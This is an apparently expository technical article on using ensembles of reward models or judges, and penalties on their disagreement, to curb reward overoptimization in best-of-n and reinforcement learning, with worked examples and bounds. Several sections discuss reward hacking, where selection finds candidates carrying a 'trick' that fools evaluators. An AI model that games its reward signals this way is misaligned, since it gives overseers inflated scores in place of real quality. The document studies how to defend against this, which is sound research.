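# Evaluator ensembles and disagreement penalties against overoptimization

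## Why picking the best-scored candidate rewards evaluator error

In many AI systems, one component proposes several candidates, such as draft answers, programs or plans, and an evaluator scores them. The system then uses the candidate with the highest score. The evaluator may be a person, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would like an output.

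Evaluators make mistakes, and picking the top score favours candidates that the evaluator overrates. Evaluator ensembles combine several evaluators' scores to weaken this effect. Disagreement penalties also lower a candidate's score when the evaluators rate it very differently. Whether either method works depends on what kind of mistakes evaluators make, and these mistakes are easiest to see with a single evaluator.

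### Proposing and judging

The simplest way to pick the best-scored candidate is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that developers also train models on these answers, as Meta did for Llama 2.

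The same pattern appears in proposals for much more ambitious systems. Eric Drexler (2023), in *The Open Agency Model*, argues that large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug should not go to one AI agent that plans and acts by itself. In his scheme, generative models propose many different plans, critics help people select among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. The system discards most of the plans. Drexler wants the critics to be "diverse" and "independent", but he also points out that one large model could fill any or all of these roles. Critics built on one model may well make the same mistakes.

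A critic might only approve or reject each plan, with the system carrying out whatever it approves. Bad plans still get through, and they make up a larger share of the approved plans when good plans are rare. Suppose one plan in ten is good, and the critic approves 90% of the good plans and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 plans it approves 90 good and 45 bad, so a third of the approved plans are bad even though the critic judged more than 94% of all plans correctly. If only one plan in a hundred is good, it approves 9 good plans and about 50 bad ones. Ranking the approved candidates afterwards does not necessarily help. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that if wrongly approved candidates are more likely than the others to get extremely high scores, the ranking step picks them more and more often as the number of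 candidates grows.

### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. The reward model is typically itself a language model with one extra output, a single number r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

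Training adjusts the reward model so that this formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 2 has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The labels can also be very noisy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third of the 300,000 labels differed from those a noiseless comparison would have given.

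Given a reward model, one needs some measure of how hard a system is optimizing against it. The usual choice is the KL divergence between the new distribution of outputs and the original one. To compute it, take an output from the new distribution, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become, and average over outputs. For best-of-n the KL divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

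which comes to about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Earlier papers treated this expression as the exact value, and Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however many candidates one draws. For long texts, where a model hardly ever writes the same response twice, the expression is close to the truth.

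Reinforcement learning, the other common method, changes the model itself so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. Developers often add a KL penalty, so training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/β), where r is the output's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from the original to increase its score.

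### Sixteen candidates and one evaluator

Suppose a system draws 16 candidates whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's score is the true quality plus an error that follows the same distribution and is independent of quality. The error averages zero, so the evaluator is unbiased.

The winning candidate has an average score of about 2.50. Its average quality is only about 1.25. The best of the 16 candidates has an average quality of 1.77, so the system also misses some of what was on offer. The reason is that a high score has two possible sources, quality and luck, and here the two vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. More generally, the expected quality of a candidate with a given score is that score multiplied by

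Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

when the means are zero and both parts are normal.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option should on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, all of it error. The curse is milder when the options differ a lot in true value, because the best option then tends to get the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some wrong figures in the original paper but did not change this conclusion.

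In the example, the winner's score overstates its quality by 1.25. The classic Bayesian remedy is to pull every estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Here that means halving every score, which removes the overstatement on average but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same candidate wins. To choose better, a system needs information about which scores deserve less trust than others. A single score per candidate does not provide that information, but disagreement between several evaluators might.

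### When more search makes the result worse

Searching more can improve the result even when the evaluator overstates its quality. In the example, drawing 100 candidates instead of 16 raises the average quality to about 1.77, which a perfect evaluator would have achieved with 16, although the overstatement also grows. Overoptimization is the worse case, in which more selection still raises the score but lowers the true quality.

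*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard early study of this problem. Measuring overoptimization requires judging the true quality of a huge number of outputs, and human judgments are expensive. The researchers therefore replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the truth. They used this reference model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimized against the smaller models with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and could score the results with the reference model at every stage.

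True quality first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. For best-of-n the curve fitted a simple formula, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

quality = d (α − β d)

Here β is a fitted constant unrelated to the penalty weight above. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), then declines. The formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 candidates, still held in tests with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results and less overoptimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

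Independent normal errors cannot produce this curve, because by the formula above, expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to heavy selection reaching unusual outputs, about which the reward model learned little in training. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

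Suppose we change the 16-candidate example so that one candidate in 1,000 contains a trick that always earns it a score of 10, although its true quality is −2. Everything else stays the same.

| Candidates drawn | Best quality available, no tricks | Winner's quality, random error only | Winner's quality, with the rare trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
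| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

The trick is usually absent among 16 candidates, but it appears 63% of the time among 1,000, and it is selected whenever it appears. An evaluator can therefore look accurate in ordinary testing and still fail badly under a wide search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) studies a similar situation using 60,000 real model responses to one prompt, with the score made misleading only among the top-scored few percent. With about 50 or more candidates, a softer selection rule, which sometimes passes over the top-scored candidate, gave about 10% more true quality than plain best-of-n, even with the top 5% affected.

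Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, which seems too strong because the theorem also allows quality to rise forever, to fall from the start, or to fall and then recover. Whether a given system overoptimizes therefore has to be tested empirically.

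The reference model that these experiments treat as the truth also makes errors, as one of Gao and colleagues' own samples shows. The question is what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 candidates, the small reward model scores "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scores an answer about tornadoes highest, though the reference model scores that answer below the sponge. Among 30,000, the top answer is about potholes, and the reference model scores it above the sponge, 0.55 against 0.48. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, and most of the ensemble experiments that followed use the same kind of reference model.

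Searching less and collecting more preference data are two obvious remedies that need no second evaluator. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty was a way of searching less. Quality depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. Collecting more data helps slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the basic design with a 70-billion-parameter reference model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most of their settings, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to the data or its square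 root fitted far worse.

### The case for several evaluators

Using several evaluators could make it possible to pick better candidates from the same search with the same kind of data, which neither remedy does. The argument for this has four premises.

1. The evaluators err differently. If two reward models overrate the same candidate by the same amount, their average overrates it by that amount too. Averaging shrinks only the part of the error that the evaluators do not share.
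2. Their errors show up as disagreement. A penalty on disagreement can act only on candidates that the evaluators score differently. It does nothing about a bad candidate that they all rate highly, and it punishes a good one if they happen to differ about it.
3. Marking down disputed candidates loses few good ones. An unusually good answer may also be an unusual answer, and evaluators may disagree most about those.
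4. The search does not find candidates on which all the evaluators err together. In the table above, a trick that fooled every member of an ensemble would win just as reliably as one that fools a single evaluator, and a wide enough search would turn it up.

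## How much error averaging removes

How much error averaging removes depends on how much of it the evaluators have in common, so it helps to split each evaluator's score for a candidate into three parts:

score = true quality + shared error + individual error

The shared error is the same for every evaluator. If five reward models all add a point for a confident tone, that point is shared error. The individual error belongs to one evaluator and is unrelated to the others' individual errors.

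*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) adds a fourth part, a constant offset for each evaluator and prompt. If an evaluator gives every answer to a question two extra points, the same answer still wins, so most of what follows omits the offset. The evaluators do need a common scale, however, because otherwise the one with the widest range of scores dominates the average.

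### The variance of the average error

Suppose there are J evaluators, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two evaluators is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J−1) ordered pairs with an average covariance of ρσ². Dividing the sum by J to get the mean divides its variance by J²:

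Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J−1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J)

In the three-part split, the shared error has variance ρσ² and each individual error has variance (1−ρ)σ². The averaged error then has variance ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/J. Averaging divides the variance of the individual error by J and leaves the shared error unchanged.

Independent evaluators would have a mean error with variance σ²/J. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent evaluators would do as well as the correlated ones:

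effective number = J / (1 + (J−1)ρ)

This equals J when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For any positive ρ it never exceeds 1/ρ, because averaging more evaluators does not remove the error they share.

| Correlation ρ | 2 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 10 evaluators | 100 evaluators | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

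At a correlation of 0.4, going from 5 evaluators to 100 adds about half an independent evaluator. Averaging five evaluators with a correlation of 0.1 removes more error than averaging any number with a correlation of 0.4. The middle row is the most realistic for current language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, reports 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

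The ceiling on how much error averaging can remove is an old result. Leslie Kish used the same correction in survey sampling, where interviewing ten neighbours gives less information than interviewing ten strangers. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a decision-maker who consults several sources with correlated errors. They found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low", and that the value of each further source can drop quickly.

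The formula assumes that all the evaluators are equally accurate. If two evaluators have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, their unweighted average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first alone. So adding a weak evaluator can increase the error even when its errors are independent of the others'.

### Five evaluators and sixteen candidates

In the earlier example, a system draws 16 candidates whose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and one evaluator scores them with an error of the same size. Suppose instead that several such evaluators score every candidate, and the system keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the mean error has variance v, the mean scores have a standard deviation of √(1+v), and the highest of the 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. On average, a fraction 1/(1+v) of the winning score is quality and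 the rest is error. The winner's average quality is therefore 1.77/√(1+v), and its score overstates its quality by an average of v times that amount.

| Evaluators | Correlation ρ | Variance of mean error | Winner's quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/a | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
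| Unlimited | 0 | 0.00 | 1.77 | 0.00 |

Averaging five evaluators with independent errors recovers about 70% of the quality lost by using a single evaluator instead of a perfect one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging five recovers a little over a third, about the same as averaging two independent evaluators, and adding more evaluators never recovers as much as half.

Averaging reduces the overstatement much more than it improves quality. At a correlation of 0.4, five evaluators cut the overstatement by 40% but raise the winner's quality by only 15%. A developer who judged an ensemble by how accurate its winning scores had become would therefore overestimate how much the winners themselves had improved.

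Scoring 16 candidates with five evaluators also takes 80 evaluations. One evaluator could instead score 80 candidates, and if drawing candidates takes little compute, its winner would have an average quality of about 1.72, higher than five fully independent evaluators achieve on 16. So as long as errors are purely random, more search seems a better use of evaluations than more evaluators, and the case for ensembles depends on situations where more search is dangerous. With the rare trick from the earlier example, which earns a score of 10 for a candidate of quality −2, the average quality of the single evaluator's winner from 80 candidates drops to about 1.43. If the trick fools only one evaluator out of five, a candidate that uses it gets a mean score of about (10 − 2 − 2 − 2 − 2)/5 = 0.4 and rarely wins, but if it fools all five, the mean is still 10.

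### A bound on the overstatement

The table's values depend on the errors being normally distributed. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof of a more general limit on the expected overstatement when a system picks the candidate with the highest mean score out of K.

1. The winner's overstatement is its own mean error, which cannot be larger than the largest mean error among the K candidates. It is enough to limit that largest error, M.
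2. Assume that the mean error z of a candidate satisfies E[exp(λz)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every number λ. Normal errors with variance v satisfy this exactly. For other errors the smallest v that works is the variance proxy, which is at least as large as the variance.
3. Since exp(λM) is one of the K terms exp(λz), and all of them are positive, it is at most their sum. So E[exp(λM)] ≤ K·exp(λ²v/2).
4. The exponential function curves upwards, so exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by a positive λ gives E[M] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.
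5. This holds for every positive λ, and the right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v). Substituting that value gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v·log K)

plus the average of the evaluators' offsets for the prompt, if they have any. Nothing in the proof requires the candidates' errors to be independent of one another.

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, rising by 58% from 16 candidates to 1,000. With normal errors, v is σ² divided by the effective number of evaluators, so the bound depends on log K divided by that number. Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.4 have an effective number of 1.92. Searching about 207 candidates with them gives the same bound as searching 16 with one evaluator, because 16 to the power of 1.92 is roughly 207. Correlation limits how much extra searching an ensemble of any size can offset. With a correlation of 0.4, even unlimited evaluators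 give that same bound at 1,024 candidates, while five independent evaluators allow over a million.

These results give an upper bound on the overstatement, which is usually much smaller. For five evaluators with a correlation of 0.4 and 16 candidates, the bound is 1.70, while the overstatement in the table is 0.74. One reason is that quality also helps a candidate win, so the winner is usually not the one with the largest error. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates with normal errors, and the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. A similar argument limits the quality lost by not picking the best candidate to twice the bound. This limit is even looser, at 3.40 in the five-evaluator example compared with an actual loss of 0.33.

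Step 2 assumes light tails, meaning that huge errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The variance alone cannot guarantee this. The rare trick raises a single evaluator's error variance only from 1 to about 1.14. With a variance of 1.14, the formula gives an upper limit of 4.0 on the average overstatement from 1,000 candidates, but the true average is about 8.4.

The errors must also average zero over the candidates that the system searches, not only over ordinary answers. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors stay centred and light-tailed at every step. They warn that repeated training against the evaluators can break this condition.

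### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models, with a separate reward model standing in for true quality. Four reward models from three model families had an effective number of only about 1.5. Small language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt. Compared with using a single reward model, averaging all four cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one writer model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The quality lost by not picking the best answer fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. This fits the pattern in the table above. However, each ensemble size was tested with only one set of reward models, so part of the difference may come from which models were in the set.

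A second test avoided that problem by comparing every possible subset of five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. All five together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the overstatement also fell clearly. The gain is real but small, and it comes from one task with a writer model that got only 3% of its answers right.

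Using a reward model as the truth also distorts the measured correlation. If the reference model overrates an answer, all the evaluators appear to underrate it together. For example, if the evaluators have fully independent errors of variance 1 and the reference has independent noise of variance 0.5, the evaluators' errors will appear to have a correlation of one third. The effective number of evaluators will then appear to have a ceiling of 3, even though it has no ceiling. If the reference instead makes the same mistakes as the evaluators, those mistakes cancel in the comparison, so the measured correlation is too low and the effective number too high.

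### Voting and the Condorcet jury theorem

Many panels of judges vote instead of averaging scores. The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p, above one half, then the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. With p = 0.7, three voters reach 78% accuracy, nine reach 90% and 25 reach 98%.

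This is because two voters added to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both of them vote against it. They turn a wrong majority into a right one p/(1−p) times as often as the reverse. For p = 0.7, they correct 7 wrong majorities for every 3 right ones they overturn.

The assumption that voters are independent is the weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots do not guarantee independence, because voters who never influence each other may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, so misleading evidence misleads many of them at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a theorem that does not assume it. In their theorem, larger groups still do better than small ones but never become infallible.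 As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

Suppose the evidence is fair in 85% of cases, and each voter is then right 80% of the time. In the other 15%, the evidence is misleading and each voter is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is then right in 71% of all cases. Nine independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 91% of the time, and a very large group of them nearly always. Because these voters share the same evidence, nine of them reach only 84% and no group gets past 85%, even though the correlation between any two voters is only about 0.22. Kohli's panel of nine language-model judges had a much larger shortfall on one dataset, reaching 72% when independent judges of the same quality should have reached roughly 94%.

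Averaging more equally accurate evaluators never increases the error variance if ρ stays fixed, but adding voters can make a vote less accurate when the votes are positively correlated. Kaniovski (2008) proves that accuracy can fall until the jury reaches a certain size, after which further members help.

Condorcet's conclusion can still hold when voters are somewhat correlated. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule converges on the right answer in very large groups if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. The ceiling of 1/ρ appears because the formula holds ρ fixed while J increases. A group can exceed it only if new members' errors are less and less related to those of existing members. This may be plausible for an electorate of millions, but it seems unlikely for a panel of judges when only a few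 developers make the underlying models.

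## Rules for combining scores: mean, minimum and variance penalty

If two evaluators give one candidate scores of 3 and 3 and another candidate 6 and 0, the averages are equal. A more cautious rule would choose the first, because the 6 may be an evaluator's mistake that the search found. Several such rules exist, and they can choose different winners from the same scores.

### The rules and what they guard against

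Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared the mean with two cautious alternatives, worst-case scoring and uncertainty-weighted scoring, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Later work has mostly used the same three rules.

The mean shrinks individual errors, but a single bad evaluator can still make a candidate rank first. If one of five evaluators overrates a candidate by 10 points, the candidate's mean score rises by 2 points. Coste and colleagues therefore do not count the mean as a cautious rule.

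The median is the middle score. It ignores how extreme the other scores are, so two evaluators out of five can score a candidate far too high without pushing the median above the highest score from the other three. If three evaluators make the same mistake, the median will be wrong too.

Worst-case scoring (WCO) gives each candidate the lowest score that any evaluator gave it. The combined score therefore exceeds the candidate's true quality only if every evaluator overrates it. In the earlier example of a rare trick that earns a score of 10, one evaluator that the trick does not fool is enough to block it. WCO also has no setting to tune. However, it always takes on the error of the harshest evaluator. If five evaluators have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is on average 1.16 below the true quality. That shift is the same for every candidate and does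 not affect the ranking, but the minimum is also noisier than the mean. Its error variance is 0.45 instead of 0.20, which makes the minimum of five evaluators about as precise as the average of 2.2.

Uncertainty-weighted scoring (UWO) subtracts a penalty from the mean:

UWO score = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how strongly UWO penalizes disagreement. The penalty guards against candidates whose high mean comes from one or two evaluators. Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5 but found that most reasonable values worked well. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the variance across an ensemble is still the most common measure of a reward model's uncertainty.

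Some systems subtract the standard deviation instead. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) subtracts a multiple of it when ranking lists of items to show users. The paper acknowledges that its experiments do not show how much the penalty itself contributes, because they compare complete scoring systems.

Using a lower quantile of the scores is a milder version of taking the minimum. A system might use the second-lowest of five scores, or average the two lowest, which is known in finance as conditional value at risk. The quantiles can also come from a single reward model. Dorka's 2024 method, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, trains one model to predict a distribution of possible scores and then optimizes the lower part of it.

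### Three candidates and five evaluators

Suppose five evaluators score three candidates as follows:

- A: 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0
- B: 4, 4, 4, 4, −2
- C: 3.2, 1.6, 3.0, 1.8, 2.9

Dividing by five, the variance is 0.004 for A, 5.76 for B and 0.44 for C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.50 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.90 | B |
| Second-lowest score | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.80 | B |
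| UWO, λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.08 | 2.28 | C |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.94 | 0.40 | 1.84 | A |
| Average of the two lowest | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.70 | A |
| Minimum (WCO) | 1.90 | −2.00 | 1.60 | A |

If the fifth evaluator has found a serious flaw in B that the other four miss, the mean, the median and the second-lowest score all lead to a bad choice. If the fifth evaluator is wrong, the four cautious rules reject the best candidate.

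UWO's choice also depends on the size of the penalty. It selects B when λ is below about 0.06, C when λ is between 0.06 and 1.15, and A when λ is higher. The scale of the scores matters too, because the variance grows with the square of the scale. If every evaluator's scores were three times as large, UWO with λ = 0.5 would select A instead of C. All the other rules in the table would select the same winners, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores. A value of λ that works for one set of reward models may therefore be far too strict or too lenient for another.

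### Why the scores need a common zero

The example assumes that a score of 2 means the same thing from every evaluator, but preference training determines only the differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt. All of its scores for a prompt can therefore be off by a constant that can vary by prompt and model.

Such constants do not change which candidate has the highest mean, but they can change which one the cautious rules select. Suppose the fifth evaluator's scores for this prompt were all 6 points higher, giving 8.0 for A, 4 for B and 8.9 for C. It still rates B far below A and C, but B now has five identical scores of 4, so the evaluators seem to agree perfectly. Every candidate's mean rises by 1.2, so B still has the highest. The minimum, which previously selected A, now also selects B, with 4.0 against 1.9 for A and 1.6 for C. UWO at λ = 0.5 does the same, with 4.00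 for B against 0.32 for A and 0.12 for C.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum and the median are meaningless when reward models use different constants. Their remedy is an extra term in training. For each pair of responses, the reward model minimizes

−log P(preferred response wins) + η (r₊ + r₋)²

where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and η is a small number, 0.01 in their experiments. The extra term pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. If a prompt has only one training pair, the model can make the sum exactly zero by shifting both scores, which leaves their difference unchanged. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, become 0.5 and −0.5. (The published formula adds the term to a quantity that training maximizes, which would reward large sums, so the plus sign there is presumably a slip.) Reward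 models trained on ratings of single outputs, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not have this problem.

The extra term fixes each evaluator's zero point only for responses like those in the training data, so the constants could still differ between evaluators on unfamiliar prompts. In best-of-n, a system could instead subtract each evaluator's average score over the n candidates, but a few extreme candidates would then shift the zero point for all the others.

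Afrin and Shihab put their evaluators on a common scale by subtracting an average from each one's scores and dividing by a measure of spread, using separate calibration data. They warn that one correction per evaluator does not remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt. *EvoLM* (2026) tried five ways of combining five small judges as a training signal. All five produced a worse model than a single judge did, scoring 66.2–67.7% against 69.3%, and the paper suggests this was probably because the judges were calibrated differently.

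Evaluators can disagree by more than a constant offset. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on top of one language model, using the same data for each. The variance of the ten scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. The layers also disagreed on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, in which any constant cancels.

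### One formula behind the mean, the minimum and UWO

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that has the mean and the minimum as its two extremes and UWO as an approximation. They imagine an opponent who weights the evaluators to make the candidate's score as low as possible. The opponent incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal ones. With J evaluators, scores r_j and weights q_j that sum to 1, the derivation is as follows.

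1. The combined score is the lowest value the opponent can reach of Σ q_j r_j + β Σ q_j log(J q_j). The first sum is the weighted average score and the second is the KL divergence.
2. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every weight must be the same, because otherwise the opponent could gain by moving weight from one evaluator to another. This makes r_j + β log(J q_j) equal for all evaluators, so q_j is proportional to exp(−r_j/β). Evaluators with lower scores get more weight.
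3. Let m be the mean of exp(−r_j/β) over the evaluators. Since the weights sum to 1, q_j = exp(−r_j/β)/(J m), and therefore log(J q_j) = −r_j/β − log m.
4. Substituting this into the expression in step 1 cancels the scores and leaves

combined score = −β log( mean of exp(−r_j/β) )

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent's weights nearly equal, and the formula gives approximately the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent can put all the weight on the harshest evaluator, and the formula approaches the minimum. For β in between, the combined score lies between the minimum and the mean, and is at most β log J above the minimum.

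If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes mean − variance/(2β), which is UWO with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, this expression is only the start of a series whose next term depends on the skew of the scores.

| β | Matching λ | A | B | C | Winner | UWO score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (mean) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.50 | B | 2.80 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.46 | C | 2.22 |
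| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.40 | 2.28 | C | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | −1.20 | 2.10 | C | −2.96 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.98 | −1.84 | 1.75 | A | −26.00 |
| 0 (minimum) | Unlimited | 1.90 | −2.00 | 1.60 | A | n/a |

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the KL penalty of reinforcement learning, which would remove the need to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and that they equate them for simplicity. The suggestion fits existing practice poorly, since Coste and colleagues combined a KL penalty weight of 0.01 with λ = 0.5, while the formula would give λ = 50. With β = 0.01, the exact formula is practically the same as the minimum. Hahami and colleagues think that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for evaluators whose variance poorly reflects their real uncertainty. Their paper is theoretical and does not test the proposed value in training.

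The same mathematics can also justify rewarding disagreement. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, averaging the ideal solution's multiplier exp(r/β) over the evaluators, with no opponent, gives a combined score of β log(mean of exp(r_j/β)). This score is never below the mean, so disagreement raises it. At β = 1, B would get 3.78. The mathematics justifies penalising disagreement only if we assume an opponent. That assumption makes sense when a system searches through many candidates, since the search favours evaluator errors much as an opponent would.

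### Where variance penalties go wrong

At λ = 1, UWO scores B at −2.96, below the −2 that its harshest evaluator gave it. A candidate that all five evaluators scored at −2.5 would therefore beat B under UWO, even though all five prefer B. The exact formula gives B about −1.2.

UWO can do this because a higher score from one evaluator raises the mean but may raise the variance by more. The combined score falls when an evaluator already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean raises its score. At λ = 1 that threshold is 0.5, and B's four scores of 4 are 1.2 above the mean. If they had been 5s, B's UWO score would have dropped from −2.96 to −4.24. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance can have the same effect. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 give 1 − 2 = −1, which is lower than the result for five scores of 0. Under the exact formula, raising any score can only raise the result.

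In best-of-n, the flaw matters mainly when the candidates are all poor or all divisive, since otherwise another candidate wins. It could do more harm in reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves and not only their order. A score of −26 would strongly discourage the model from writing anything like B, although four of the five evaluators liked it.

Five scores also give a very rough estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from J of them is √(2/(J−1)), or about 71% for five evaluators. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 evaluators. With five, if the true variance is 1, the estimate falls between 0.12 and 2.8 in 95% of cases. Two candidates about which the evaluators are equally uncertain can thus get very different penalties by chance. For five independent evaluators with error variance 1, a penalty with λ = 0.5 adds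 noise with a standard deviation of about 0.28, while the error left in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.45.

The exact formula also works poorly with small ensembles. It depends heavily on the lowest scores, and five evaluators may not include a harsh one, so the combined score is too high on average. When β is small, a single low score can dominate the result. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, despite its flaw. They suggest lower quantiles when extreme scores are common.

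### Comparing the rules on the same candidates

Afrin and Shihab, who tested all 31 subsets of five reward models (see the previous section), also compared several rules for combining scores on the same answers. A writer model with 360 million parameters produced 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They used part of the data to set up the rules and kept 120 problems for the final test.

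The comparison covered the mean, the minimum, a penalty on the standard deviation and two more complex methods. Covariance weighting gives more weight to accurate evaluators and to those whose errors are less correlated with the others'. For the earlier pair of evaluators with error variances of 1 and 4, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 cut the combined error variance to 0.8, from 1.25 with equal weights. Calculating these weights requires examples with known answers. The other method, CARE, models the biases that evaluators share and tries to separate them from quality. The comparison also included the single evaluator that had done best on the other data.

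| Rule, using all five evaluators | Correct answers selected (120 problems) |
|---|---|
| Best single evaluator | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |

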